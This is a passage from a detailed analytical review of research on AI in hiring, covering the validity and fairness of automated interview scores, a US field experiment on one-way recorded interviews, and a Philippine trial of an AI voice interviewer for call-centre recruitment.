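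The largest gap was among applicants for maintenance jobs at a large manufacturer, one of the five employers whose samples the study used to test prediction. Black applicants there scored 0.20 standard deviations below white applicants. The effect on pass rates depends on the cut-off. If half of the white applicants pass, about 42 percent of the Black applicants do, an impact ratio of 0.84. If only a fifth of the white applicants pass, the ratio drops to about 0.74, below the four-fifths line. The study's description of the gaps as "trivial to small" is accurate for the averages, but an employer with a strict cut-off could still fall below that line.

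### What a validity of .24 means

The study's most valuable result is the correlation between interview scores and job performance, because few sellers publish one. None of the five employers' samples was used to train the models.

| Workers | Measure of performance | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre health insurance sales | Revenue relative to marketing spending | 228 | .27 |
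| Call centre of a sporting goods chain | Supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys | 165 | .23 |
| Insurance call-centre customer service | Customer satisfaction survey | 259 | .26 |
| Maintenance at a manufacturer | Supervisor's rating on a three-point scale | 292 | .20 |
| Insurance call-centre customer service | Supervisor's rating on a three-point scale | 180 | .23 |

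The correlation between interview scores and job performance averages .24 across the five samples, weighted by sample size, with 1,124 people in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of about .18 to .29. In four samples the workers took the interview before they were hired, and in the other they already had the job. Liff and colleagues conclude that the scores can predict performance "across a wide variety of jobs and industries", but four of the five samples came from call centres, and the only one from another kind of work had the lowest correlation. The scores seem to work for people whose job is talking to customers.

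To see what .24 means, suppose that scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, and take a person who scores above the median. The chance that this person also performs above the median is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

which is 50 percent when *r* is 0 and 100 percent when *r* is 1. At .24 it's about 58 percent. So if an employer picked 100 people from the upper half of the scores, about 58 would turn out to be better than the median worker, against 50 if it had picked at random. At .42, the figure for structured interviews in the meta-analysis by Sackett and colleagues, it would be 64.

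A more selective employer gains more. If it hired only the top fifth of applicants by score, its hires would perform on average about a third of a standard deviation above the whole pool, or at about the 63rd percentile. The advantage per hire is modest, but the scoring can pay for itself when a call centre hires hundreds of people a year and scoring one more interview costs little.

The AI's figure isn't directly comparable with .42, which is a corrected figure. Liff and colleagues applied no corrections because they knew too little about how each employer had used the scores. The uncorrected figure for interviews with human raters is .32, which by the same formula gives 60 good picks in 100, only two or three more than the AI's 58.

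Correcting the AI's figure instead gives a similar result. With the reliability of .60 that Sackett and colleagues assumed, .24 becomes .24 / √.60, or about .31. This is rough, because sales revenue and customer surveys have their own kinds of noise. If the employers had also rejected low scorers, the true figure would be higher. These models probably predicted performance somewhat less well than structured interviews with human raters usually do, but better than unstructured interviews, which Sackett and colleagues put at .19 after correction.

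The study can't show how human raters would have done with the same recordings, because nobody collected independent ratings of those applicants. The paper acknowledges this and proposes a study that would compare both human and automated scores with job performance.

HireVue had previously claimed much higher validity. Landers's audit quotes a company figure of .47, uncorrected, from 20 studies with 83,569 people, but Landers objects that the company's materials describe the outcomes too briefly for readers to judge the figure. The 2021 white paper lists six studies of custom models, which are trained directly on a particular employer's outcomes, with correlations from .25 to .49. The .49 comes from 53,194 applicants for flight attendant jobs. The white paper describes what was predicted as "hiring outcomes", which suggests that the model predicted whom the airline hired, not how well they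 worked. If that study was among the 20, it supplied nearly two-thirds of the people behind the .47.

The custom models might still predict better than the general ones, since they are trained on the outcome itself. But Landers also found, in his review of HireVue's game-based tests, that the company did not always use separate data to build and check a test, so the .24 from the 2024 study is the safer estimate.

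### Fifteen scores or one

HireVue sells a separate score for each competency, and an employer can give more weight to one, such as Team Orientation, so it matters whether the scores measure different things (discriminant validity). In 2020 Landers asked for a table of correlations among the competencies, which was missing from the company's materials. The 2024 study includes one, based on 48,252 interviews across 34 organisations.

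Scores for different competencies correlated at .58 on average, close to the .66 correlation between a model's scores and human ratings of the same competency. Communication scores correlated at .74 on average with scores for the other competencies, but only at .66 with evaluators' ratings of communication. Safety and Compliance scores correlated at .58 with Composure scores from the same interview, but only at .51 with Safety and Compliance scores from a second interview with the same applicant. How an applicant was doing that day affects both scores from one interview, which may raise the correlation between them. Still, much of what each score measures seems to be a general impression of how good the answers were.

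The way HireVue built the models probably contributes to this. Before training the 15 models, its staff tuned RoBERTa on interview transcripts to predict evaluators' ratings of communication. Every model then used the same 768 numbers from RoBERTa to represent an answer, so they all start from input already tuned to predict communication ratings. Evaluators also rated communication at the same time as the competency the question was about.

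Liff and colleagues reply that competencies aren't meant to be pure traits and that some should overlap, since a conscientious person is likely to do well on Dependability, Drive for Results, and Safety and Compliance. The same word can also count in several models because it turns up in answers to different questions. They point out that 13 of the 15 models agreed significantly more with human ratings of the same competency than with the other models. Human interviewers have the same trouble. In a 2004 study that Liff and colleagues cite, ratings of the same quality in two interviews agreed less than ratings of different qualities did.

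The comparison with human interviewers is fair, and it is a reason to be cautious about blaming AI for the overlap. The 13 out of 15 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares a model's agreement with people on one quality against its agreement with other models on different qualities. A more informative test would measure how closely a model's Composure scores agree with people's ratings of the same applicants' Dependability. If that agreement were nearly as high as the agreement on Composure, the labels would mean little. The study had no such ratings, because evaluators judged each answer only on communication and the competency its question targeted. The authors also call for this kind of study.

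The .24 is for scores averaged over all the competencies in an interview, so it supports ranking applicants on the total. It doesn't support using scores on single competencies, such as Composure or Problem Solving, to choose between two applicants with the same total.

### Evidence from outside the company

The main academic precedent is *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2021, in the journal's 2022 volume), the study of mock interviews discussed earlier. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues had no ties to HireVue and had a grant from the US National Science Foundation. They recorded 1,073 mock interviews with students and online workers, in three samples, and trained models to rate five broad personality traits from words, voice and facial movements. They tested reliability on a fourth sample of 99 people.

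Researchers trained two sets of models on the same interview videos. One set learned to predict how observers rated the speakers' personalities, and the other learned to predict how the speakers rated themselves. The models trained on observers' ratings did clearly better. Their scores agreed with observers' ratings in samples they had not been trained on and distinguished between traits, although their reliability was mixed. The models trained on self-ratings showed little evidence of reliability or validity.

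This is probably because interviewers' and models' ratings are both based only on what the person does in the video, while people rating themselves also draw on private thoughts and feelings, and on how they would like to see themselves. A model trained on interviewers' ratings therefore learns to predict the impression a person makes. That can be useful to an employer, since impressions matter in many jobs, but it isn't the same as knowing what the person is like.

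HireVue's models follow the more successful approach, and they did better than Hickman and colleagues' models on the two measures that can be compared, agreement with interviewers and retest correlation. Liff and colleagues report the earlier study's figures as .37 and .50. They attribute their higher figures partly to detailed rating scales and to having evaluators rate one answer at a time instead of a whole interview. HireVue also had far more data.

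*Beyond traditional interviews* (2024) reports on a mock interview in which 710 people answered eight questions on video. The models explained 32 percent of the variation in observers' ratings of extraversion and conscientiousness, but only 12 percent of the variation in participants' ratings of themselves. Accuracy improved when the question was relevant to the trait, which supports HireVue's practice of writing questions for each competency. When participants were retested after seven months, their scores were less stable than personnel selection usually requires. The models also often widened the gap between men and women in favour of women, so a model can exaggerate a difference already present in the ratings it learns from. HireVue uses its β term to prevent this.

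Stevenor et al. trained models on practice interviews and then applied them to 107 people in interviews where something was at stake. Like HireVue's models, these used numerical representations of text from RoBERTa and a checklist of words. The scores were closer to interviewers' ratings than to applicants' self-ratings or their referees' ratings. But the scores for different traits were hard to tell apart, as were the human ratings. All the scores except the one for emotional stability also correlated strongly with the number of words the applicant spoke, which is understandable because longer answers contain more of the words on the checklist. Applicants who talk at length may deserve higher scores if they give more evidence, but some are just talkative.

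Stevenor et al. also compared the scores with supervisors' later ratings of 25 people who got the job, and found weak to moderate correlations that were not statistically significant. The sample was too small for this to count much against the method. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant, and it would take roughly 130 people to have a good chance of detecting one of .24. Employers care most about whether the scores predict job performance, and the best evidence on that for scored recordings is still the company's own data on 1,124 workers, most of them in call centres.

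## A US hiring experiment with one-way interviews and AI scores

Four economists have since tested recorded interviews on real job applicants, with public research money. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) describe the field experiment in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University in Australia. They randomly assigned applicants to different procedures during ordinary hiring. From April 2024 they advertised jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and content creators, and 3,296 people applied. They studied who finishes a one-way interview, and whether software or professional recruiters score the answers better.

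Avery and colleagues do not name the interview platform or its scoring tool, saying only that more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies used the platform. They planned to hold the recorded interviews on Hirevue, according to the trial's public registration, *The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment* (Avery, 2024). If they kept to that plan, the results are relevant to the scoring models described in the previous section.

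### Who finished

Every applicant received an email saying they had passed the first stage. The next step was assigned at random. One group only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. A small group booked a Zoom interview with a person. Everyone else received an invitation to a one-way interview with five questions, such as how they had coped with a change of plan at work. They had a minute to practise each answer and up to two minutes to record it. The invitation specified whether AI or the hiring team would rate the answers. The Zoom interviewer read out the same five questions and could not depart from them.

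| Next step | People invited | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live Zoom interview | 94 | 68% |
| One-way interview, all formats | 2,535 | 40% |
| Audio, rated by people | 653 | 44% |
| Audio, rated by AI | 643 | 42% |
| Video, rated by people | 598 | 39% |
| Video, rated by AI | 641 | 36% |

One-way interviews cut completion by 45 percentage points, so more than half of the people who would otherwise have continued dropped out. Live Zoom interviews cut it by 17 points. The comparison group only had to click a link, so the 45 points measure the effect of adding a one-way interview. The 28-point difference between the Zoom and one-way groups is a better measure of the effect of removing the live interviewer.

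That second figure is less certain because the Zoom group had only 94 people. Given sampling error alone, their true completion rate could be from about 59 to 77 percent, and Avery had warned in the registration that the group might be too small. In *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology*, a 2025 conference abstract, the same researchers reported that live interviews deterred only 9 percent of applicants, compared with 20 percent in the 2026 paper (17 points out of 85). A footnote in the newer paper still gives a live completion rate of 79 percent. Both versions show a large gap between live and recorded interviews.

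Completion was 3 points lower when applicants were told that AI, rather than a human, would rate them, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points. In contrast, *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026), an online experiment published by the IZA research institute, found that bringing an LLM into the evaluation reduced applications, and more so among women. But its participants decided whether to apply under each of four kinds of evaluation, so they could compare them. In the hiring experiment, each applicant saw only one kind, as applicants normally do.

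The one-way interview seems to have shrunk the applicant pool without changing its quality much, because strong applicants left at about the same rate as the rest. Among the most experienced tenth, who had at least 14 years of relevant work, completion fell from 89 percent with the click to 36 percent with the one-way interview. Among the tenth with the best résumé scores, it fell from 92 to 44 percent. Avery and colleagues stress the loss of the most qualified people, but the size of the drop depended on how the paper measured qualification. Across its eight measures, the drop ranged from 38 points for people who held a leadership job a year later to 53 points for the most experienced, compared with 45 points overall.

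Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a one-way interview, though both were about equally likely to click the link. As a result, the pool of people who finished was about 5 points more male. The test of whether the interview itself widened the gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). There was no similar pattern by race.

### Why people drop out

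To find out why, the researchers recruited 606 Americans with matching skills through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants. All said they would apply for the advertised job if they were looking for work. Half read an invitation to a one-way video interview and half read one to a live interview, and everyone rated how likely they were to complete the interview. The average rating was 8.0 out of 10 for the one-way interview and 8.8 for the live one.

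People invited to the one-way interview thought that 35 percent of applicants had received an invitation, while those invited to the live interview thought 21 percent had, so the one-way group expected more competition. They also rated the one-way process as less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 against 7.8 for the live interview. The two groups expected the same pay, similar working conditions and about the same effort. Discomfort with technology did not significantly predict their answers.

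Perceived unfairness seems to matter more than expected competition. In the researchers' regression, each additional point of perceived fairness is associated with a rating 0.38 points higher on the likelihood scale, so the 1.2-point difference in fairness accounts for about 0.46 of the 0.76-point gap between the two formats. The difference in expected competition accounts for about 0.15. The fairness figure is only a correlation, though, and people who dislike recorded interviews for other reasons may also call them unfair.

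Avery and colleagues tested the effect of competition by telling participants either that 75 percent of applicants had been invited or that only 3 percent had. The average likelihood was 6.5 when participants were told 75 percent and 8.5 when they were told 3 percent, and the effect was much the same for live and recorded interviews. Employers like one-way interviews because they can invite everybody, but doing so is part of what puts people off. The researchers suggest that employers select more strictly before the interview and tell applicants that they have done so.

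Surveys of job seekers give lower and more varied figures, and companies with a commercial interest ran most of them. Greenhouse, which sells an AI interviewer, reported in May 2026 that 38 percent of 1,200 US job seekers had quit a hiring process because it included an AI interview, and another 12 percent said they would. HR Grapevine's *Making a bad system worse* (2026) gives the UK figures from the same survey as 30 and 19 percent. The most common reason among US respondents was a pre-recorded video interview scored by AI with no person present, which 33 percent cited, while 26 percent cited a required AI-led interview.

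Newer surveys asked people what they would do next time. In Greenhouse's autumn survey of 2,832 job seekers in five countries, 10 percent said they would withdraw if they could not talk to a person at first, another 36 percent would prefer to send only a written application, and 27 percent would choose an AI-led interview, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026). In a poll of 1,000 full-time UK workers by the careers company Careerminds, 11.2 percent said they would withdraw on learning that the first interview was with AI, and only 30.9 percent would continue without hesitation, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026).

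These numbers measure different things. Greenhouse's 38 percent counts people who have ever walked away, possibly over dozens of applications, while the experiment tracked a single application. The 10 and 11 percent are intentions, and people are poor at predicting whether they will finish an interview. The Prolific participants gave the one-way interview 8 out of 10, but only 40 percent of real applicants completed it. Many of the other 60 percent may have put it off or found another application more promising, without ever deciding to withdraw. Non-completion was higher, at 75 percent, for micro1's AI interviewer, which, unlike the one-way interview, responds to what applicants say.

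### The same interviews, scored twice

The second half of the experiment used 1,019 completed one-way interviews. The platform's AI tool scored the transcripts, without access to faces, voices or résumés. Four experienced evaluators from an international recruitment firm watched or listened to the recordings and scored them with the same rubric, on communication and one other quality per question. The evaluators did not know that software was scoring the same people or that they were in an experiment. Most interviews had one human rating. All four evaluators rated 100 of the interviews, and their scores on these correlated at .66.

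The software and the recruiters ranked people differently, and their scores correlated at only .43. Noise in the human ratings alone would lower the correlation only to about .81 (the square root of .66), so most of the disagreement must have some other source.

Some of the difference is related to applicants' sex and race. The researchers put both sets of scores on a common scale, measured in standard deviations from the average. They grouped Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants as under-represented minorities, and white and Asian applicants as the majority in technology jobs.

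| Group | AI score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.14 | −0.05 |
| Men | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Under-represented minorities | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| White and Asian applicants | −0.06 | +0.06 |

The software scored women about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men. The recruiters scored men about a tenth of a standard deviation higher than women, though this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

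Who gets hired depends on who ranks near the top. In the top quarter by human score, 63 percent of applicants were men and 30 percent were from under-represented minorities. In the top quarter by AI score, 48 percent were men and 37 percent were from under-represented minorities, so the AI's group had 15 points more women and 7 points more minority applicants. The paper also reports differences of 21 and 12 points for the top tenth, but that comparison is uneven because tied human scores put about a quarter of applicants in the recruiters' "top 10 percent."

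The AI's shortlists are more diverse, as Avery and colleagues report, but they may not pass a test for adverse impact. Men made up 59 percent of the people scored. From the paper's shares, about 20 percent of men and 31 percent of women reached the AI's top quarter, which gives men an impact ratio of about 0.65, well below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. The recruiters' top quarter gives women a ratio of about 0.84, which is above the threshold. An employer that selected the AI's top quarter would have a larger disparity to justify under the four-fifths rule than one that selected the recruiters' top quarter.

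The correct gap between women's and men's average scores is unknown. More women had dropped out, so the women who finished may have been stronger on average than the men who finished, in which case the women's average score should be higher. The applicants' later careers offer a partial check.

### What the scores predicted

About a year after the applications, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found about 80 percent of them. They recorded whether each person had a new job or role, whether those who had been unemployed now had work, and whether the person's job title was senior. They had preregistered only the first two measures.

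The figures below are regression coefficients in percentage points, so a value of 7.2 means that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2-point higher chance of the outcome.

| Outcome a year later | AI score alone | Human score alone | AI, with human score in the same model | Human, with AI score in the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
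| In work, if unemployed before | 7.9 | 1.2 | 8.8 | −2.0 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 | 7.7 | −4.0 |

The AI scores predicted all three outcomes better than the human scores did. For new jobs, Avery and colleagues say the AI's coefficient is 0.095, more than double the others, but their table gives 0.072, which is 1.8 times the recruiters' 0.039. In the joint model, the two scores differ by 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.3, and a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in thirteen. The human scores barely predicted the other two outcomes, so "twice as good" isn't a useful description there.

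The AI and recruiter scores only weakly predicted whether applicants had a new job or role a year later. About 44 percent of all applicants did, and the chance was about 51 percent for someone one standard deviation above average on the AI score. The correlation with having a new job was about .14 for the AI score and .08 for the recruiter score.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody observed how these people performed in the advertised jobs, or in any job. A new job within a year is a sign of success for someone who was looking, but this measure counts a good programmer who chose to stay put as a failure and a person who took a worse job as a success. Seniority is a weaker measure still, because people with senior titles in 2025 were often already senior in 2024. Once the researchers controlled for experience and education, the AI's link with seniority was no longer significant at the usual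 5 percent level. Out-of-date LinkedIn profiles are less of a worry, since the results held among people who had recently reacted to a post.

To get a new job, a candidate must also pass another employer's hiring process, and many employers use the same kind of software. Someone whose answers score well on the platform's tool will tend to do well wherever a company uses it, whether or not they are good at the work. This could give the AI score an advantage over the recruiters even if it doesn't identify better workers. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the possibility that the score does identify better workers, but comparing supervisors' ratings after hiring would.

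The AI interview scores also cover only people who finished the interview. An employer has to weigh any gain in prediction against the applicants it loses, a loss that résumé scoring avoids. The researchers ran a commercial résumé-scoring tool on nearly everyone. Among people who completed a one-way interview, a résumé score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of a new job. The résumé score predicted new jobs better than the recruiters did and nearly as well as the AI interview score.

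The paper's figures allow a rough comparison for an employer hiring 20 people from 1,000 applicants. If it ranks them by résumé, about 850 stay in the process, and about 55 percent of the 20 chosen would have a new job within a year. If it adds a one-way interview, only 400 stay in, but ranking them on both résumé and interview scores raises the figure to about 61 percent. With 30 applicants for five places, the two methods do about equally well, because losing half of such a small pool offsets the benefit of the interview scores. If getting a new job is a fair measure of applicant quality, one-way interviews are most useful to employers with many applicants.

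### Why the recruiters did worse

The researchers looked for three known weaknesses in human judgment.

One is anchoring, where a first impression affects later judgements. The recruiters' scores for the later answers correlated above .80 with their score for the first, compared with .49 to .56 for the AI. Each extra question also improved the AI's prediction of who got a new job, while the recruiters' prediction hardly changed after the first answer. The recruiters clearly formed one overall opinion, but the first answer may not have caused it. Their scores for the later answers correlated with one another above .83, which is higher than a shared link to the first answer alone would produce. The recruiters may have been judging the person rather than each answer. To test for anchoring, the researchers would need to shuffle the order of the answers.

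Recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day. Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews over 15 days, in random order. Their scores were low in the late morning, rose around midday and rose again in the evening, and the scores they gave later in the day predicted new jobs less well. The AI's scores were level across the same hours. Because the software did not depend on the recruiters' working day, this mainly confirms that stronger applicants did not happen to come up at particular hours.

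The third weakness is that the recruiters' scores were bunched together, which makes it hard to separate good applicants from very good ones. Nearly half fell between 3 and 4 on the five-point scale, while the AI's scores spread out in a bell shape. Recruiters who used more of the scale tended to predict careers better, but Avery and colleagues acknowledge that this is very weak evidence because there were only four recruiters.

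Averaging the scores of three recruiters would help only a little. By the standard formula for averaging ratings, it would raise reliability from .66 to about .85 and the link between the human score and new jobs from 3.9 points to about 4.4, still well below the AI's 7.2.

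## An AI voice agent interviewing call-centre applicants in the Philippines

In a field experiment in the Philippines, software interviewed the applicants and people judged them, whereas in the American experiment software judged recorded answers. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment outsourcer that belongs to the call-centre company Teleperformance, took part while hiring customer service staff between March 7 and June 7, 2025. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report the results in *Voice AI in Firms*. Most of the detailed figures come from an earlier version with the same title, released in August 2025 (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025).

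### Anna and the recruiters

PSG, recruiting on behalf of large American and European companies, received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month and required fluent English. Call centres lose staff quickly, so PSG interviews most people who show interest. It has no fixed number of places to fill, and a recruiter can make an offer to anyone who seems good enough.

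Of these applications, 67,056 were eligible and were randomly assigned to one of three conditions, in proportions set by PSG. An AI voice agent called Anna was assigned 40,103 applicants, recruiters were assigned 13,557, and the remaining 13,396 could choose between the two. About three-quarters of the applicants had applied online, and the rest had walked into a PSG recruitment centre. Recruiters interviewed online applicants by phone and walk-in applicants in person. Walk-in applicants interviewed by Anna took the call on a phone at the centre.

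Anna and the recruiters used the same interview guide, which has 14 topics and takes 10 to 20 minutes. It starts with where the applicant heard about the job and how long the commute would be. It then covers motivation, education, pay and past jobs, and ends with the next steps and the applicant's questions. The guide suggests asking former call-centre workers how many calls they handled, what results they got and why they moved on. Both Anna and the recruiters could reword questions and follow up on anything that seemed to need it, such as a gap between jobs.

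Anna uses the usual chain of speech recognition, LLM and speech synthesis. Its recogniser handles Filipino-accented English, and its LLM had extra training on thousands of earlier interviews. Anna starts by saying that it is the firm's AI recruiter and asking whether the applicant has a few minutes. It also explains that a human recruiter will review the recording and make the decision.

Applicants who got through the interview took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results, rated the interview as poor, medium or good (1 to 3), and decided whether to make an offer. Recruiters did this in all three conditions, so the experiment tested an AI interviewer without any AI scoring.

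### Offers, starts and retention

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants in the condition | Recruiter interviewed | AI interviewed | Difference per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 10 more |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 10 more |
| Still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 8 more |

In relative terms, the AI group had 12 percent more offers, 18 percent more job starts and 17 percent more people still employed after a month. Each recruiter judged many applicants, so the estimates are less precise than the size of the trial suggests. Allowing for that, the true gain in offers is probably between 3 and 17 per 1,000 applicants.

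The 17 percent gain in retention came from more applicants starting work, not from a higher share of them staying. In both groups, 82 percent of the people who started were still there a month later. More people started in the AI group because more of its applicants received offers, and because 68 percent of those offers led to a start, compared with 65 percent in the recruiters' group. The difference in starts per offer is less certain than the difference in offers. Among people who accepted an offer, the gap in starts is 3.5 percentage points after controlling for applicants' backgrounds, with a standard error of 2.2, so it could be due to chance.

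The 2026 version adds that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Jabarian said in *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (Chicago Booth Review, November 2026) that the AI group's advantage in retention lasted up to four months.

PSG got more acceptable workers from the same number of applicants, which is very useful to a company that hires everyone above a certain standard. But an employer with five vacancies has little use for 12 percent more offers. It would want the top five people to be better, and the experiment didn't measure that.

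PSG's recruiters expected the AI to do worse than it did. In a survey after the experiment, 61 percent of the 173 who answered thought the AI's interviews would be of lower quality than their own, and 48 percent thought its hires would leave sooner. Only 15 percent predicted a higher offer rate. Most respondents had already reviewed some of the AI's interviews, but recruiters may not be neutral judges of software that does part of their job.

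### Consistent questions as the explanation

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because its interviews were more alike, which they call "controlled variance". Suppose one recruiter asks about the commute and another forgets. Someone comparing their records can't tell whether the second recruiter's applicant lives nearby or was never asked. If every applicant gets the same topics in much the same order, differences between the records are more likely to be differences between the applicants. The AI still varies its follow-up questions, so it can pursue an unexpected answer.

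The transcripts support the first part of this. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an online summary of a January 2026 version of the paper, reports that the AI covered 45 percent of the guide's topics on average, compared with 38 percent for recruiters. The AI also kept closer to the guide's order (a correlation of 0.53, against 0.33 for recruiters) and wording (a similarity of 0.59, against 0.43). These averages show that the AI followed the guide more closely, but they are only indirect evidence that its interviews varied less.

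To find out whether this affected hiring, the 2025 version first examines which features of recruiters' interviews were associated with job offers. Offers were more common when the applicant and recruiter had more exchanges and when the applicant used a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences. They were less common when the applicant asked many questions or often just said "okay" or "yes". The AI's interviews had more of the features associated with offers and fewer of those associated with rejection.

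The researchers also had an LLM label interviews "comprehensive" if they covered at least eight topics, opened and closed naturally, and kept the applicant engaged. It gave this label to 42 percent of the AI's interviews and 39 percent of the recruiters'. Among applicants interviewed by recruiters, those with comprehensive interviews were 34 percentage points more likely to get an offer, or about 10 points after controlling for test scores and other differences. Multiplying these gaps by the AI's higher share of comprehensive interviews gives roughly 1 extra offer per 100 applicants without controls and half an offer with them. Offers actually rose by 1.03 per 100, so this difference could in principle explain between half and all of the gain.

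However, interviews are often short because the applicant didn't qualify. Recruiters ended 25 percent of their interviews because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the site, while the AI ended only 7 percent that way. It is reasonable to skip the other topics once an applicant has been ruled out, so counting these interviews makes the recruiters look less thorough than they were. It also exaggerates the link between thoroughness and offers.

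It also suggests a simpler reason for the extra offers. Applicants have almost no chance of an offer if a recruiter cuts off the interview after three minutes. The AI usually kept going, and a recruiter later saw the whole conversation alongside the test scores. Some applicants may have got offers because their interviews weren't cut short.

Judging by the sample sizes in the 2025 version, the researchers had transcripts for about 68 percent of applicants in the AI group but only 14 percent of those in the recruiters' group. If PSG was likelier to record some kinds of recruiter interview than others, the two sets of transcripts can't be compared fairly. The counts of offers and starts cover all applicants, so they aren't affected.

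### Recruiters knew who had asked the questions

Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted themselves. When the AI conducted an interview, a recruiter judged it, knowing that the AI had conducted it. The two groups therefore differed in whether the judge had taken part in the interview, as well as in who asked the questions. At the walk-in centres, they also differed in whether the interview was face to face.

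Recruiters gave the AI's interviews higher marks than their own, with averages of 2.01 and 1.90 out of 3 at the walk-in centres, where they had to record a score. They rated 15 percent of applicants "poor" after an AI interview, compared with 28 percent after a human one, and 68 percent "medium", compared with 54 percent. The share rated "good" was almost the same.

The AI may have drawn better answers from weak applicants, or recruiters may judge halting answers more generously when they hear them on a recording than when they have just conducted the interview themselves.

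The extra hires don't seem to have been worse, since they stayed in the job at the same rate and were equally productive. This is the best evidence for Jabarian and Henkel's view that recruiters had better information, because the extra hires should have been worse if recruiters had simply become too lenient. But it also fits the possibility that recruiters' usual standard was too strict. If they had been turning away people who could do the job adequately, anything that made them more generous would have produced more hires of the same quality.

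The way recruiters used the scores fits poorly with the theory that the AI's interviews contained more usable information, since one would then expect recruiters to rely on them more. When a recruiter had held the interview, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a chance of an offer that was 10 percentage points higher. After an AI interview, the difference was only about 7 points. The language test counted for somewhat more after AI interviews, at about 14 points compared with 11.5, though this second shift is no longer statistically significant once online applicants are included.

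There are two replies to this. First, a recruiter's score for their own interview may partly reflect a decision they had already made, so it would track their offers closely even if the interview revealed little. Second, two-thirds of the AI's walk-in interviews got the same middle score, so the score couldn't do much to separate applicants. But the second reply also weakens the theory in one respect, because a three-point scale that puts most people in the middle conveys little information, whatever the transcript contains.

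In a further experiment, one recruiter could interview an applicant and another could judge the recording, which would show how much of the effect comes from judging someone else's interview. The researchers could also check whether interview scores predict who stays in the job, and whether they predict it better when an AI conducts the interview.

### Faster interviews, slower decisions

The AI was available at any hour, and among online applicants who started a job, the median time from application to the first interview attempt was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 days with recruiters. But the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with recruiters, as the delay had moved from scheduling interviews to reviewing them. The whole process, from application to first day at work, took 22 days with the AI and 19 with recruiters, although that difference could be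 due to chance.

Slow reviews risk losing applicants in this market, because people often apply to several recruiters at once. Among people who got an offer, 92 percent accepted in the AI group and 94 percent in the recruiters' group, a gap that could be due to the delay or to chance. The delay may also have slightly improved the AI group's results, since applicants who are still interested after a week are probably more likely to turn up for training.

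Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview costs $2.48 when a recruiter in the Philippines conducts it and between $1.30 and $3.03 when the AI does, depending on the seller's prices. They assume a one-off set-up fee of $10,000. At the lowest AI price, an employer would recover the fee after 8,475 interviews, and at the highest it never would. In a high-wage country, where they estimate that a recruiter costs $6.37 per interview, the employer would recover it after about 2,000 to 3,000. These estimates exclude the cost of reviewing the interview. Someone still has to do that, and it probably takes longer for a recruiter who didn't conduct the interview.

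### How applicants reacted

PSG's applicants received the same invitation whether they were assigned to the AI or to a recruiter, so they found out who was interviewing them only when the interview began. In the transcripts, 5 percent of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7 percent because the AI stalled or crashed. The 5 percent is much lower than the dropout that Avery and colleagues found for one-way interviews, but their applicants knew the format before deciding whether to take part, while PSG's learned it only after answering the phone.

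Among applicants who could choose between the AI and a person, 78 percent chose the AI. A far smaller share of job seekers in Greenhouse's survey said they would do so, but these applicants were choosing with a real job at stake. Convenience probably explains much of the preference. The online form told applicants that they could schedule the AI's call at their convenience, while an interview with a person would depend on the recruiter's availability. Online applicants who didn't answer in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. Online, 82 percent chose the AI, compared with 69 percent at the walk-in centres, where recruiters asked the question. Applicants who expected AI to be good for them at work were also somewhat more likely to choose it.

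Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person, averaging 3.14 against 3.37 on the six-level language test and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 on the reasoning test. An employer could therefore treat the choice as a clue to ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up paper in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the experiment's data to model the effects of ignoring or using that clue. If employers ignore the choice, they hire more people, including more poor matches, so applicants gain and employers lose. If employers use the choice without telling anyone, they hire more accurately, strong applicants gain and weak ones lose. When everyone knows that the choice counts, weak applicants still end up worse off than under random assignment. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how applicants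 behave. Still, an employer that offers a choice out of courtesy should probably hide each applicant's choice from whoever makes the hiring decision. PSG did this for online applicants, but recruiters at the walk-in centres knew what applicants had chosen.

PSG also sent a survey to 19,200 applicants, and 14 percent completed it. Respondents in the AI group were about as willing to recommend the company as those in the recruiters' group (8.97 against 8.84 out of 10) and rated the interviewer's quality about the same, but they found the conversation less natural.

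Applicants in the AI group were also less likely to report gender discrimination by the recruiter, at 3.30 percent compared with 5.98 percent in the recruiters' group. The relative difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.02), but only 22 people in the recruiters' group reported discrimination. At the AI group's rate there would have been 12, so the finding depends on about ten people in a survey that most applicants didn't answer. It also reflects how applicants felt, and doesn't show whether the AI interviews changed women's chances of an offer.

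### What the result covers, and who was involved

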